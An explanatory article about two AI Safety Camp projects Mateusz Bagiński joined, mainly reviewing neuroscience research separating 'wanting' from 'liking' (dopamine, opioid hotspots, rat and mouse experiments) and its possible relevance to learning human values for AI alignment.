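# Mateusz Bagiński's AI Safety Camp projects, 2023 and 2024

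## AI Safety Camp and the two teams Bagiński joined

Mateusz Bagiński writes on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish their work, and took part in two editions of AI Safety Camp (AISC). The camp is a part-time, mostly online programme in which small teams, each under a research lead, spend some months on one AI safety project. In 2023 Bagiński joined a team that set out to review the neuroscience of human values. That project led to Bagiński's long LessWrong review, "'Wanting' and 'liking'". In early 2024 Bagiński joined a second team, which worked on the agent structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also have an agent's structure inside. That project led to a LessWrong post by the research lead, Alex Altair.

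Both projects belong to research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. The problem involves both engineering and working out what people value. IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, points out that most widely deployed AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that acts in line with people's preferences will also act in line with their values. But preferences and values can differ. For example, someone who watches videos until three in the morning has shown a preference for videos, but may well regret it the next day.

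The 2024 project falls under agent foundations, theoretical research on what agents are, how they reason and what goals are. An agent is, roughly, anything that picks its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Researchers in this field mostly use mathematics and simplified models rather than trained AI systems. They hope that a clear account of what it takes to have a goal will help others recognise goals in real systems, and eventually choose what those goals are.

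### From proposal to presentation

The first camp took place in 2018. In the early editions, the groups came up with their own projects and a mentor advised them. Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), based on interviews with participants, gives a lukewarm account of the mentoring. Most mentors put in few hours, so the participants made the decisions and the mentor gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. Steiner also noted that the camp had just changed its format so that projects came from the mentors. Bagiński joined after that change, and in both years somebody else had posed the team's question before he applied.

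For the eighth edition, in 2023, the organisers posted the project proposals on 5 January and gave people two weeks to apply. Applicants had to pick a project, argue for researching it and suggest how to start. The organisers screened the applicants, and the research leads then interviewed candidates and chose their own teams. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp edition 8* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Uustalu, 2023) reports fourteen teams, one for each project offered in January.

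Work began with an opening weekend on 4 and 5 March. Each team then met weekly, and members otherwise set their own hours, with a minimum of ten a week. The research lead set the direction, changed it when the plan failed, and did research like everyone else. A team coordinator, who could also be the research lead, scheduled meetings and checked on people's tasks. A grant had fallen through before applications opened, and the organisers could not promise anyone a stipend.

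According to *AISC end of program presentations* (2023), every team was to present its work at the end of the programme, over the weekend of 15 to 18 June, with some sessions open to the public. The format did not require teams to finish a paper.

The 2024 edition, the ninth, followed much the same pattern on a different schedule. Leads applied in September, revised their proposals with the organisers' help in October, and picked their teams in December. The teams worked from mid-January to mid-April. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, an appeal for donations from January 2024, the organisers counted 130 participants in 26 projects and said they were running the edition without funds. By the end they put the number of participants at 159, the most of any edition so far. The staff of two, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, was the smallest. With about eighty participants to each organiser,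 most of the help a project got came early, as written feedback on the proposal, and after that the team depended on its lead.

The camp survived to run a tenth edition in 2025 and recruit for an eleventh in 2026. For the eleventh, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* again asks the person with the idea to choose the team and guide the work. The organisers present the programme as a way into the field as much as a source of research, and their *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* speaks of participants who "try their fit, find careers and start new orgs". Producing a finished result is therefore only part of a camp project's purpose, and it would be unfair to judge Bagiński's two teams as if they had been funded research groups.

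### Who was on the two teams

| | 2023, eighth edition | 2024, ninth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Literature Review of the Neurological Basis of Human Values and Preferences | Does sufficient optimization imply agent structure? |
| Research lead | Linda Linsefors | Alex Altair |
| Other members | Mateusz Bagiński, Oliver Bridge, Tim Gothard, Rasmus Herlo | Mateusz Bagiński, Einar Urdshals, Tyler Tracy, Jasmina Nasufi, Amaury Lorin, Alfred Harwood |
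| Main post | "Wanting" and "liking", 30 August 2023 | Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem, 29 April 2024 |

One name in the 2023 column is uncertain. Bagiński thanks Bridge, Gothard, Linsefors and a "Rasmus Jensen" at the top of the review, but the camp's list has Rasmus Herlo. These may be the same person, though no source confirms it.

Linsefors was an organiser of the camp as well as a research lead. At the first camp, Linsefors worked with three others on what became a paper about reinforcement learning, and at the second joined Jan Kulveit and Alexey Turchin on a team that examined the assumptions people make about human values. The 2023 project took up human values again, this time by studying the brain.

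LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page, which collects posts about the programme, lists Bagiński as the only author of the review and Altair as the only author of the 2024 post. But the camp credits the 2024 post to all seven members of the team, and Altair names the six others as teammates without saying who contributed which idea. The review is therefore Bagiński's work, with feedback from the team. The 2024 post is Altair's account of a shared project, and it is unclear which of its ideas came from Bagiński.

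Bagiński does not seem to have returned for a third camp. The 2025 team lists do not include Bagiński. The camp's 2026 announcement names only project leads, and Bagiński is not one of them but may have joined someone else's team.

### The 2023 project: why study the brain?

Linsefors's team gave two reasons for the project. First, alignment researchers want AI systems to respect human values, so understanding how those values work may help with alignment, or even be necessary for it. Second, most people care about other people, and nobody knows how to build an AI that does. If researchers understood how the brain produces that concern, they might be able to reproduce it in a machine.

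The strength of the first reason depends on how much one can learn about values without studying the brain. Value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from their behaviour, reports or other evidence, does not obviously need neuroscience, since people learn their friends' tastes without it. But any inference from behaviour to values needs some theory of how values produce behaviour, and the simplest theory, that people choose what they value most, is false. Another team at the same camp, led by En Qi Teo, was working on an example: people tend to stick with default options, such as a preset tip or a place on the organ donor register. An algorithm that took every choice at face value would mistake this inertia for a preference. Neuroscience could plausibly play a modest role here by showing which processes lie behind a choice and which of them have much to do with what the person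 cares about.

The second reason is the more ambitious, and the team qualified it with a "maybe". Others had the same hope at the time. *Computational anatomy of human values*, which appeared in April 2023 while the camp was running, argues that some degree of alignment to a moral code must be possible for an intelligent agent, because human values exist and guide what people do.

The author offers the neuroscience that follows as a speculative hypothesis and a first attempt. The existence proof is sound but proves rather little, since the brains that produce concern for others also produce cruelty and indifference. Human kindness may also depend on things an AI would lack, such as a childhood spent in other people's care, so a mechanism that works in people could fail in a machine.

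### Eight levels

The team did not look for values in any one place in the brain. It divided the subject into eight levels, from chemistry to society, and planned to gather the studies of value that belonged to each:

1. Transmitters and receptors: the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and the molecules that pick them up.
2. Single neuron properties: what makes an individual cell fire, and how strongly.
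3. Neural engrams and ensembles: groups of cells that store a memory or fire together.
4. Functional regions and nuclei: parts of the brain with a recognisable job.
5. Inter-regional circuitries: the connections through which those parts affect each other.
6. Cortical states and global changes: conditions of the whole brain, such as sleep or high alertness.
7. Single agent decision-making: what one person or animal chooses.
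8. Multi agent social behaviour: what several of them do together.

The team justified its broad scope by arguing that values leave traces at every level, and that each level might offer a starting point for building something similar into an artificial neural network.

Concern for other people's welfare is an example of a value that can be described at two of these levels. At the level of brain regions, a study from outside the camp, *Neural coding of human values is underpinned by brain areas representing the core self* (Leszkowicz, Maio and colleagues, 2021), used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of nerve activity. It compared "self-transcendence" values, which move people to act for others and for the environment, with "self-enhancement" values, which move them to act for their own benefit. In regions along the midline of the cortex, the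 brain's outer layer, self-transcendence values were associated with activation and self-enhancement values with deactivation. Other researchers had already linked these regions to social processes and to a person's sense of self. A second comparison, between openness to change and conservation, showed no difference.

At the level of single-agent decision-making, a researcher could give each volunteer some money, let them pass part of it to a stranger, and record how much they give as giving becomes more expensive. Unlike the scan, this measures how far the concern goes in practice, but it doesn't distinguish concern from a wish to look generous. A scan might help with that if people with a stronger midline response also gave more when nobody was watching. Even then, an engineer would have only a correlation and a location, which is still far from a design.

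The example also shows a difficulty with the eight levels. Neuroscientists often use "value" for how much an option is worth to an animal at a given moment, such as a drop of juice to a thirsty monkey. Alignment researchers usually mean something more like what a person cares about on reflection, such as generosity. Studies of transmitters and single cells mostly concern the first kind of value, and studies like that of Leszkowicz and colleagues concern the second. A review that covered all eight levels would have had to explain how the two are related, which may be the hardest question in the subject.

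It also involved a lot of reading. At the camp's minimum of ten hours a week, five people working for fifteen weeks have about 750 hours in total, or fewer than a hundred for each level.

### The report and the side study

The team was still writing when the camp ended. In its summary, in the collection by Remmelt and colleagues, the team promised a joint report on the eight levels and the studies found at each. It still had literature to read and results to combine, and expected to finish "within the next few months". Separately, one member had looked more closely at part of the seventh level, the difference between liking something and wanting it, and planned to publish an overview in July.

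That overview was Bagiński's review, which came out on 30 August, about a month late. The collection of summaries, published on 9 September, still listed the review as due in July, so the team had probably written its entry around the closing weekend and not updated it.

No joint report or recording of the team's closing talk has turned up. LessWrong lists no such report among its posts about the camp, and the camp credits the team with a single output, the review. This side branch seems to be the only part of the project that was published, without any findings the other members made at the remaining levels.

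## How wanting and liking come apart in the brain

Bagiński's review grew out of one level of the 2023 team's plan. In it, Bagiński explains other people's studies, most of them on rats and mice, to readers who work on AI safety. Much of the research comes from Kent Berridge's group at the University of Michigan.

People usually want things because they like them or expect to like them. The review begins with this explanation, which Bagiński calls naive, and then gives exceptions. Animals have a sex drive before they have had any sex, and some people keep taking a drug long after they have stopped enjoying it. People can also like something without wanting it. Bagiński remembers the podcaster Julia Galef saying that she really likes apples but never comes to desire them.

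### Four concepts

Bagiński describes such cases using two distinctions from Berridge and his Michigan colleague Terry Robinson. The first is between motivation and pleasure. The second is between conscious states and basic reactions, which can occur without awareness and which researchers can measure from outside. Quotation marks around a word show that it refers to the basic reaction.

| | Motivation | Pleasure |
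|---|---|---|
| Basic reaction | "Wanting": a phone buzzes, and its owner reaches for it despite meaning to finish an email | "Liking": a newborn licks its lips at a drop of sugar water |
| Conscious state | Wanting: someone decides to learn Spanish and signs up for a class | Liking: someone sips a coffee and notices how good it tastes |

"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull of a reward or its cue. Conscious wanting also requires the person to have the goal in mind, expect it to be pleasant and intend to get it, and perhaps to know which actions would bring it about. Bagiński reads "pleasant" broadly, to include approving of how things turn out. Otherwise someone who works hard at a thankless task would not count as wanting to finish it.

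The basic reactions also affect people who are unaware of them. In an experiment that Bagiński cites, volunteers saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them, and the faces changed how much they then drank.

Nobody knows how "liking", the basic reaction to a reward, becomes liking, the conscious feeling of pleasure. Bagiński guesses that the reaction has to be strong enough to spread from its own circuit to the rest of the brain, which is how one leading theory of consciousness explains conscious perception in general.

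### How to measure "liking" in a rat

Researchers can fairly easily tell what a rat wants, because the rat will work to get it. Pleasure is harder to detect because the rat can't report it, so researchers watch its face. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) compares the method to how parents judge whether a baby enjoys the family's food.

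Researchers run a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube and film the animal. In slow-motion playback, they count positive reactions, such as tongue protrusions and paw licks, and negative ones, such as gapes and headshakes. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, so the test works even on an animal with no motivation to eat.

These reactions can change with experience. A rat that falls ill after a sweet taste will later gape at it. So although the reactions occur in infants born with almost no cortex, as Bagiński points out, they are not just fixed reflexes for swallowing food or spitting it out. They seem to show how good or bad a taste is for the animal at that moment, though not whether the animal feels anything. The method is also limited to taste, and researchers know much less about "liking" for company, safety or play.

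### Hot spots and the dopamine network

The "liking" circuit is small. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" of about a cubic millimetre in two structures deep in the brain, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral pallidum. When researchers stimulate a hotspot with the right chemical, the animal shows more "liking" for the same taste. Each structure also has a coldspot, where stimulation reduces "liking". The hotspot is in front of the coldspot in the accumbens and behind it in the pallidum.

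Opioids, which include morphine and the brain's own painkillers, are the main chemicals that produce "liking". But an opioid that increases "liking" in the accumbens hot spot reduces it in the neighboring cold spot. The area that produces positive reactions can also grow in calm surroundings. In stressful surroundings it shrinks, and the area that produces fear expands.

"Wanting" depends on a wider network, in which dopamine is the main chemical messenger. Its core is the mesolimbic pathway, which runs from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens. A second pathway runs to the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning. Bagiński suggests that conscious wanting may depend on this second pathway.

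The two systems are only partly separate. Stimulating a hot spot usually increases "wanting" along with "liking", and many chemicals that increase "wanting" there do not increase "liking". It is therefore easier to increase "wanting" alone than "liking" alone, and most of the evidence comes from cases where only "wanting" increased.

### Too little dopamine and too much

In the 1980s most researchers, including Berridge and Terry Robinson, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, rats without dopamine should stop licking their lips at sugar. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed earlier work and reported a new study of dopamine-depleted rats. Those that had lost 98–99% of their dopamine in the accumbens and dorsal striatum never ate or drank on their own, but they made the normal faces when a sweet solution ran into their mouths. They could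 also still learn to dislike the taste.

Mice born without dopamine give similar results. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, Richard Palmiter's group deleted the gene for an enzyme needed to make dopamine. The mice seem normal at birth, then eat less and less and die at about three weeks. L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts to dopamine, keeps them alive. Bagiński writes that the drug restores their dopamine to normal levels, but 10% of the normal level in the striatum is enough for them to eat normally.

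Without the drug, the mice hardly drink. But when researchers offered them both sugar water and plain water, they learned to prefer the sugar water as strongly as ordinary mice do. *Dopamine in the Brain* describes another test, by Siobhan Robinson and colleagues, in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. Caffeine got the mice moving while they still had no dopamine. The next day, on L-DOPA, they showed they had learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them. However, the mice had lacked dopamine since birth, so their brains may have developed other ways to learn.

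Peciña and colleagues (2003) tested the opposite case, mice with too much dopamine, in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*. When running down a runway for a sweet reward, these mice left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and were harder to distract. But when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths, the mutant mice showed no more "liking" than ordinary mice.

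The mice in this experiment were "knockdowns", which still had 10% of the dopamine transporter, the protein that clears dopamine away after its release. Their dopamine was 70% above normal. Bagiński describes such mice as having almost triple the normal amount, because researchers had knocked out the transporter gene. The "almost triple" figure can come from misreading 170% of normal as 170% *above* normal, and the mistake was already in the secondary literature that Bagiński used. The difference between knockdown and knockout also matters because mice with no transporter grow poorly, as *Hyperactivity and impaired response habituation in hyperdopaminergic mice* notes, and that would complicate any study of appetite.

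Bagiński also writes that extra dopamine doesn't affect learning, but the mice on the runway learned in fewer trials, perhaps because they were keener to run. In *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006), researchers trained mice before raising their dopamine. The mice then worked harder at what they already knew, so dopamine can improve performance without new learning. Other tests found that knockdown mice learned no faster than normal mice, which supports Bagiński's statement.

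### The cue for salt

The most striking experiment in the review is from *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), by Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) and Berridge. They trained twelve rats with three metal levers that slid out of the wall. When one lever appeared, a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, flowed into the rat's mouth. Sugar followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats soon nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

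After at least fifty pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they kept ignoring the third. When their salt balance returned to normal, they lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

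In a separate group of 21 rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. The salt lever and salt deficiency together raised Fos in the ventral tegmental area, the accumbens and other parts of the "wanting" network. The increase was 1,700% in the front of the shell, the outer part of the accumbens. Deficiency without the lever raised Fos less, and in fewer places. The exact percentages are uncertain because the 21 rats were divided among four conditions.

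Bagiński presents the result as a case in which wanting and liking separate, which is true only in a limited sense. The rats approached a cue for something they had always disliked, so their motivation did not come from past pleasure. But their "wanting" and "liking" changed together. Over 80% of the rats also made "liking" faces at the salt lever, and they "liked" the salt itself when it arrived later that day. Elsewhere in the review, Bagiński mentions a clearer example, in which researchers make an animal "want" an intensely unpleasant stimulus by stimulating its central amygdala while it encounters that stimulus.

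To explain the salt result, Mike Robinson and Berridge use an equation from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form it is

Ṽ = (r + log κ) + γV′

Here Ṽ is the cue's current pull, r is the value the animal has learned for it, and γV′ is the value of what is likely to follow, discounted for delay. The factor κ represents the current state of the body and brain. In the state in which the animal was trained, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. Suppose r is −2 and γV′ is 0. If salt deficiency raises log κ to 5, the pull becomes +3, and the rat approaches a lever it avoided the day before.

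A single κ for all cues would also have made the other two levers more attractive, which did not happen, so the change must be specific to salt. Mike Robinson and Berridge propose that the rat remembers which taste the lever predicts, and that its new need gives that taste a new value. Most of this explanation depends on the rat's memory, which the equation leaves out.

### Addiction and Parkinson's disease

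Terry Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction is largely a disorder of "wanting". In susceptible people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug and its cues, and the change can last for years. The cues then trigger ever stronger "wanting", even if the drug gives the same pleasure as before or less. This would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

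In one study they describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said that both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Some may have felt an effect too faint to report, but the study is still good evidence that a drug can direct behaviour without the user noticing any pleasure.

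The theory is not meant to explain all drug use. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people with an addiction take drugs to escape withdrawal or other distress, and deny only that this is the main problem. Bagiński is a little too dismissive when he writes in a footnote that withdrawal doesn't fit the data.

Patients with Parkinson's disease lose dopamine, and many become apathetic, but they rate sugar and milkshakes as highly as healthy people do. A few patients who take L-DOPA (Bagiński cites 3–4%) develop dopamine dysregulation syndrome, in which they may crave their medication or compulsively gamble or seek sex, sometimes with no history of such behavior. The ratings are better evidence that wanting and liking are separate, because the syndrome by itself doesn't show how much the patients enjoy what they do.

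In another footnote, Bagiński suggests that obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may also involve "wanting" without "liking", and calls naltrexone the most successful drug for it. The claim about naltrexone is wrong. Clinical guidelines recommend drugs that raise serotonin, usually selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, along with behavioural therapy. Naltrexone blocks opioid receptors, and doctors use it mainly for alcohol and opioid dependence. Better evidence for a link with dopamine is that some patients who do not respond to serotonin drugs improve when doctors add an antipsychotic, which blocks dopamine receptors.

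It is less clear how often wanting and liking separate in ordinary life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, treats the separation as an exception that often arises when drugs, experimenters or illness interfere with dopamine. The animal evidence fits that description, since nearly every experiment involved a lesion, a mutation or an injection. Compulsive phone checking may be an everyday example, but Bagiński bases this on personal experience.

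### Does dopamine teach or motivate?

The main rival to the "wanting" account of dopamine is about learning. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. In the standard model,

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is now the reward just received and each V is a prediction of future reward. If a monkey expects juice worth 5 and gets juice worth 8, with nothing more to come, the error is +3 and the monkey should raise its prediction.

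*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Schultz, Dayan and Montague found this pattern in the brain in 1997. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more at an unexpected reward, did not react to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward did not come.

Later experiments tested whether the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food normally learns nothing about a light added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the added cue, apparently because the extra dopamine replaced the missing surprise.

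Supporters of incentive salience reply that dopamine neurons may reflect learning that happens elsewhere. The nerve that makes a trained dog salivate at a bell also changes with learning, but nobody thinks the learning happens in that nerve. They also point to the mice that learned without dopamine, and to the salt experiment, in which a learner that relied only on stored values would have avoided the lever until it tasted the salt again.

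The salt experiment rules out the simplest learning model, but a modest extension of that model might explain the result. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond less than usual when a normal rat tastes salt, but strongly when a salt-deprived rat does. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* reproduces such responses with a model in which the reward depends on the body's needs. To approach the lever before tasting anything, the animal would also have to remember which taste the lever predicts, as in Mike Robinson and Berridge's explanation.

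Better evidence for incentive salience comes from differences between individual animals. When a lever signals that food is about to drop into a dish, some rats (sign-trackers) go to the lever and others (goal-trackers) go to the dish. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food. But according to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, a 2026 review, the dopamine response moves from the food to the lever only in sign-trackers, and blocking dopamine prevents rats from becoming sign-trackers while leaving goal-tracking intact. If dopamine signalled only prediction errors, the two groups should look alike.

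However, the evidence has gone against the strong form of the "wanting" account, in which dopamine plays no part in learning. Long and Masmanidis (2025), in *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, call that view "difficult to defend" and argue that dopamine's main role is in learning, with a smaller one in starting movements. The mice that learned without dopamine do not refute this, since dopamine can be enough to cause learning without being necessary for all of it. The 2006 experiment on excess dopamine does not settle the matter either, because it raised the steady firing of dopamine neurons but did not change their short bursts, which are the main concern of the learning account.

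The standard learning model also has problems. Dopamine neurons differ in what they respond to, and dopamine in the accumbens can rise steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports an experiment in which dopamine also signalled errors in predicting neutral cues, when no reward was involved. Some researchers now combine the two accounts. *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction*, a 2026 review, treats prediction errors and incentive salience as parts of one process, in which an animal learns what a cue predicts and the cue comes to attract it.

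The distinction between wanting and liking does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because neither account requires that dopamine produce pleasure. Bagiński's claims about dopamine are less secure. He says he is not comparing hypotheses and refers readers to Berridge for a comparison, but Berridge has argued for one side since 1989.

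## What pleasure is for, and what the review offers to alignment

Towards the end of the review, Bagiński asks why pleasure evolved at all. An animal that wants food, water and mates, and learns which cues predict them, seems to have what it needs to survive without enjoying anything. Bagiński gives three answers, which he calls tentative, and notes that more than one could be true.

In a footnote he considers whether pleasure is a spandrel, a by-product of evolution with no use of its own. He thinks "liking" probably isn't one, because it has its own brain circuits. He thinks conscious liking probably isn't one either, if it follows naturally from "liking" plus whatever makes things conscious. That seems backwards, since a trait that follows automatically from two others is a good candidate for a by-product.

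### New targets for old motivations

The first answer, which Berridge seems to favour, is that evolution gave animals a few motivations and pleasure lets them acquire more. Genes could not have specified a desire to win chess tournaments, but a brain that comes to pursue whatever it has enjoyed can use its old machinery for seeking food to seek chess wins.

Berridge credits the idea partly to the psychologist Anthony Dickinson, and Bagiński illustrates it with a story that Dickinson and Bernard Balleine tell in a chapter of *Pleasures of the Brain*. On holiday in Palermo, Dickinson ate his first watermelon in a market square and found it delicious. That evening he was sick from too much red wine. A couple of days later, thirsty again, he walked back to the square for more watermelon. The sight of the slices made him briefly nauseous, but he remembered how good they had been and took a bite.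 It tasted disgusting, and he has never knowingly eaten watermelon since.

In Bagiński's shorter version, Dickinson already loved watermelon, but the fuller story is that the taste was new to him. This matters because people and animals tend to develop aversions to new tastes rather than familiar ones, which explains why Dickinson came to dislike watermelon and not wine.

*Preference vs Aversion*, a set of lecture notes by the philosopher Stephen Butterfill, presents the puzzle of why Dickinson set out if he already had an aversion to watermelon, and how one bite could have caused the aversion if he didn't. Dickinson and Balleine answer that two systems control behaviour. A reflex system links tastes to reactions such as gagging, and a planning system works from beliefs and desires. The illness had changed only the reflexes, so Dickinson still desired watermelon until he tasted it and felt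 disgust. On their theory, the purpose of conscious pleasure and displeasure is to give the planning system values that reflect the body's needs.

They tested the idea on thirsty rats, which learned in one session to press a lever for sugar water, a drink new to them. The rats then received an injection that made them mildly ill. When they next had the lever, which no longer delivered sugar water, they pressed it as much as if they had never been ill. Other rats, which tasted the sugar water again in a separate cage before this test, were reluctant to press. In a fuller version of the experiment, some rats became ill too late to connect the illness with the sugar water, and some tasted plain water in the separate cage. Only rats that had both fallen ill promptly and tasted the sugar water again pressed less.

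This is good evidence that a reward's value for planned action can lag behind the body's reaction to it. It is weaker evidence about *conscious* pleasure, because the second taste produced a bodily reaction and presumably a feeling, and either might have changed the rats' behaviour.

Pleasure may help an animal acquire new desires, but the gut can do this too. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) describes experiments in which an animal licks a flavoured liquid while a tube delivers something else straight to its stomach. If the stomach receives nutrients, the animal comes to seek out the flavour, but its "liking" for the taste rises much less than its "wanting".

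### Why did the salt rats not need a taste?

The salt-deprived rats described earlier went to the salt lever before they had tasted salt while deprived, whereas Dickinson had to taste the watermelon again. Bagiński notes the difference but does not explain it. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, tries to explain it in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*.

Byrnes distinguishes a learned general estimate of how good a plan is, which can cover outcomes far in the future, from learned predictions of particular bodily events, such as salt on the tongue or nausea, which fade quickly with delay or distraction. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine these bodily predictions with the body's current needs. In the salt experiment, the lever appeared for eight seconds and the salt followed at once, so the rat strongly predicted salt. Its innate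 circuits now treated salt as good. In experiments like Balleine's, a rat has to press a lever, walk to a food tray and open a flap. At the lever, the prediction of food in the mouth is too weak for hunger or fullness to make much difference.

The best evidence for this is something Balleine noticed by accident in 1992. Rats that had learned to press while hungry still pressed often when full, but seldom opened the flap. So their fullness affected only the last step. The smell of food at the flap might explain that result, though a later experiment found that delay matters too. Similarly, Dickinson felt nauseous when he saw the fruit, but not on the walk to the market.

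In January 2026 Byrnes added a correction, saying that some bodily predictions must reach further ahead in people than he had allowed. After the second tasting, even the distant prospect of watermelon would presumably have made Dickinson feel sick.

### Preparing the body, signalling and adjusting

Bagiński's second answer concerns the outward reactions. Saliva begins to digest food, licking the lips collects stray bits, and stomach movements prepare it for a meal. Other animals can also see some of these reactions, so in social species evolution may have exaggerated them as signals. This is plausible for faces and saliva, but it doesn't explain why an animal also has an internal state that changes what it later does. Researchers could test the signalling idea by checking whether animals react more visibly in company and whether the others use what they see. Bagiński adds that signals can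 evolve to mislead. If these have, faces are a less reliable measure of "liking" than most of the research assumes.

The third answer is that pleasure adjusts behaviour already under way, so an animal that tries something and likes it does more of it. The rats in the sugar-water experiment, by contrast, stopped pressing as soon as they earned and tasted a sip. However, as Bagiński says, the taste might affect behaviour directly rather than through pleasure, and it may be impossible to separate the two effects.

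Dayan has another answer, which is not among Bagiński's three: pleasure makes learning faster. Food benefits an animal only after digestion, by which time it has done many other things and can't easily tell which of them paid off. A sweet taste gives an immediate estimate of the benefit. Dayan adds this estimate, φ, to the standard prediction error:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

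Suppose a morsel of food is worth 1 once digested. When the animal tastes it, φ rises from 0 to 1, which immediately gives the animal a learning signal of +1. At digestion, r is 1 but φ falls back to 0, so the signal is 0 and the benefit is not counted twice. With an artificial sweetener, φ rises in the same way, but r is 0 at digestion, so the fall in φ gives a signal of −1, which cancels the earlier +1. Pleasure therefore speeds up learning without changing what the animal finally learns.

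In Dayan's simulation, a very sweet flavour with no nutrients quickly becomes attractive and then loses all its value, while a nutritious flavour with no sweetness gains value slowly but ends up with the highest value. Dayan knew of no experiment that had tested this exact comparison. The theory also requires the estimate to last until digestion, and animals that eat two different pellets less than two minutes apart already have trouble telling which had which effect. Still, the theory answers Bagiński's question more directly than his own three suggestions do, because "wanting" and learning might eventually be enough, but an animal that learns slowly may starve first.

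### When does "liking" become conscious?

This leaves open why some pleasure is conscious. Bagiński's guess that "liking" has to be strong enough to spread before it becomes conscious comes from global workspace theory. In that theory, the brain does most of its processing locally and without awareness. When activity related to a stimulus passes a threshold, it reaches many regions at once, and the person can then talk about the stimulus, remember it and use it in planning. Conscious pleasure would then be useful because the systems that plan and reason could take it into account.

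This is speculation, as Bagiński says. His evidence, which he calls minor, is that experiments on unconscious "liking" use the same technique as workspace researchers to hide faces from awareness. The evidence may be even weaker than he says, because the technique stops people from seeing the face, so the experiments don't test what happens when someone is fully aware of a stimulus but only weakly "likes" it.

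A better test would vary the pleasure while people remained aware of the stimulus. Volunteers could sip sugar solutions of increasing strength and rate each one while researchers recorded facial muscle and brain activity. If Bagiński is right, some weak solutions should taste sweet and produce a slight facial reaction but no reported pleasure. Above a certain strength, reported pleasure should appear suddenly, along with activity across much of the brain. A smooth rise in all three measures would count against a threshold.

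Bagiński and Dickinson also disagree about what needs explaining. Bagiński thinks phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to have an experience, is an illusion, so his conjecture concerns only which information the rest of the brain can use. Dickinson and Balleine think the felt awfulness of the watermelon changed Dickinson's desire.

### What an AI could learn from a phone habit

Little of the review is about AI. Bagiński hopes it will inform safety work, especially work that draws on neuroscience, but he proposes no method. He makes one comparison with an existing theory of values, shard theory, which holds that a person's values are many separate drives, or shards, each active in particular situations. The brain builds these shards during life, as rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them.

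Bagiński finds this similar to Berridge's account of pleasure, except that in Berridge's account some motivations are present from the start. The salt experiment supports Berridge on this point, since the rats approached the salt lever without ever having found strong salt rewarding. But Byrnes points out that the rats may at times have been slightly short of salt, eaten slightly salty food, and generalised from that.

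The distinction between wanting and liking is more directly useful for value learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes how alignment research mostly treats human values as preferences, and IEAI notes that developers often train models on people's rankings of responses. But someone might check their phone a hundred times a day, hardly enjoy it, and say every evening that three times would be plenty.

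An AI that learned only from choices would conclude that this person loves checking the phone, and might send more notifications. An AI that learned from pleasure, perhaps by reading facial expressions, would conclude that the phone is nearly worthless. But it would also undervalue a visit to a dying relative, which most people wouldn't want to miss even though few enjoy it. An AI that learned from considered judgement would limit the phone to three checks, which is probably the best of these results. But judgements can also mislead, because people say what sounds respectable or misjudge themselves. Bagiński suggests that someone may sincerely believe they want something that never moves them to act.

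An earlier team at the camp worked on this problem. In *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning* (2018), a LessWrong post by Nandi, the team separated liking, wanting and approving. An AI would estimate liking from faces, body language or questionnaires, wanting from behaviour, and approving from what people say. It would then combine the three scores. One of the team's formulas is

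R = −(100 − L)² − (100 − W)² − (100 − A)²

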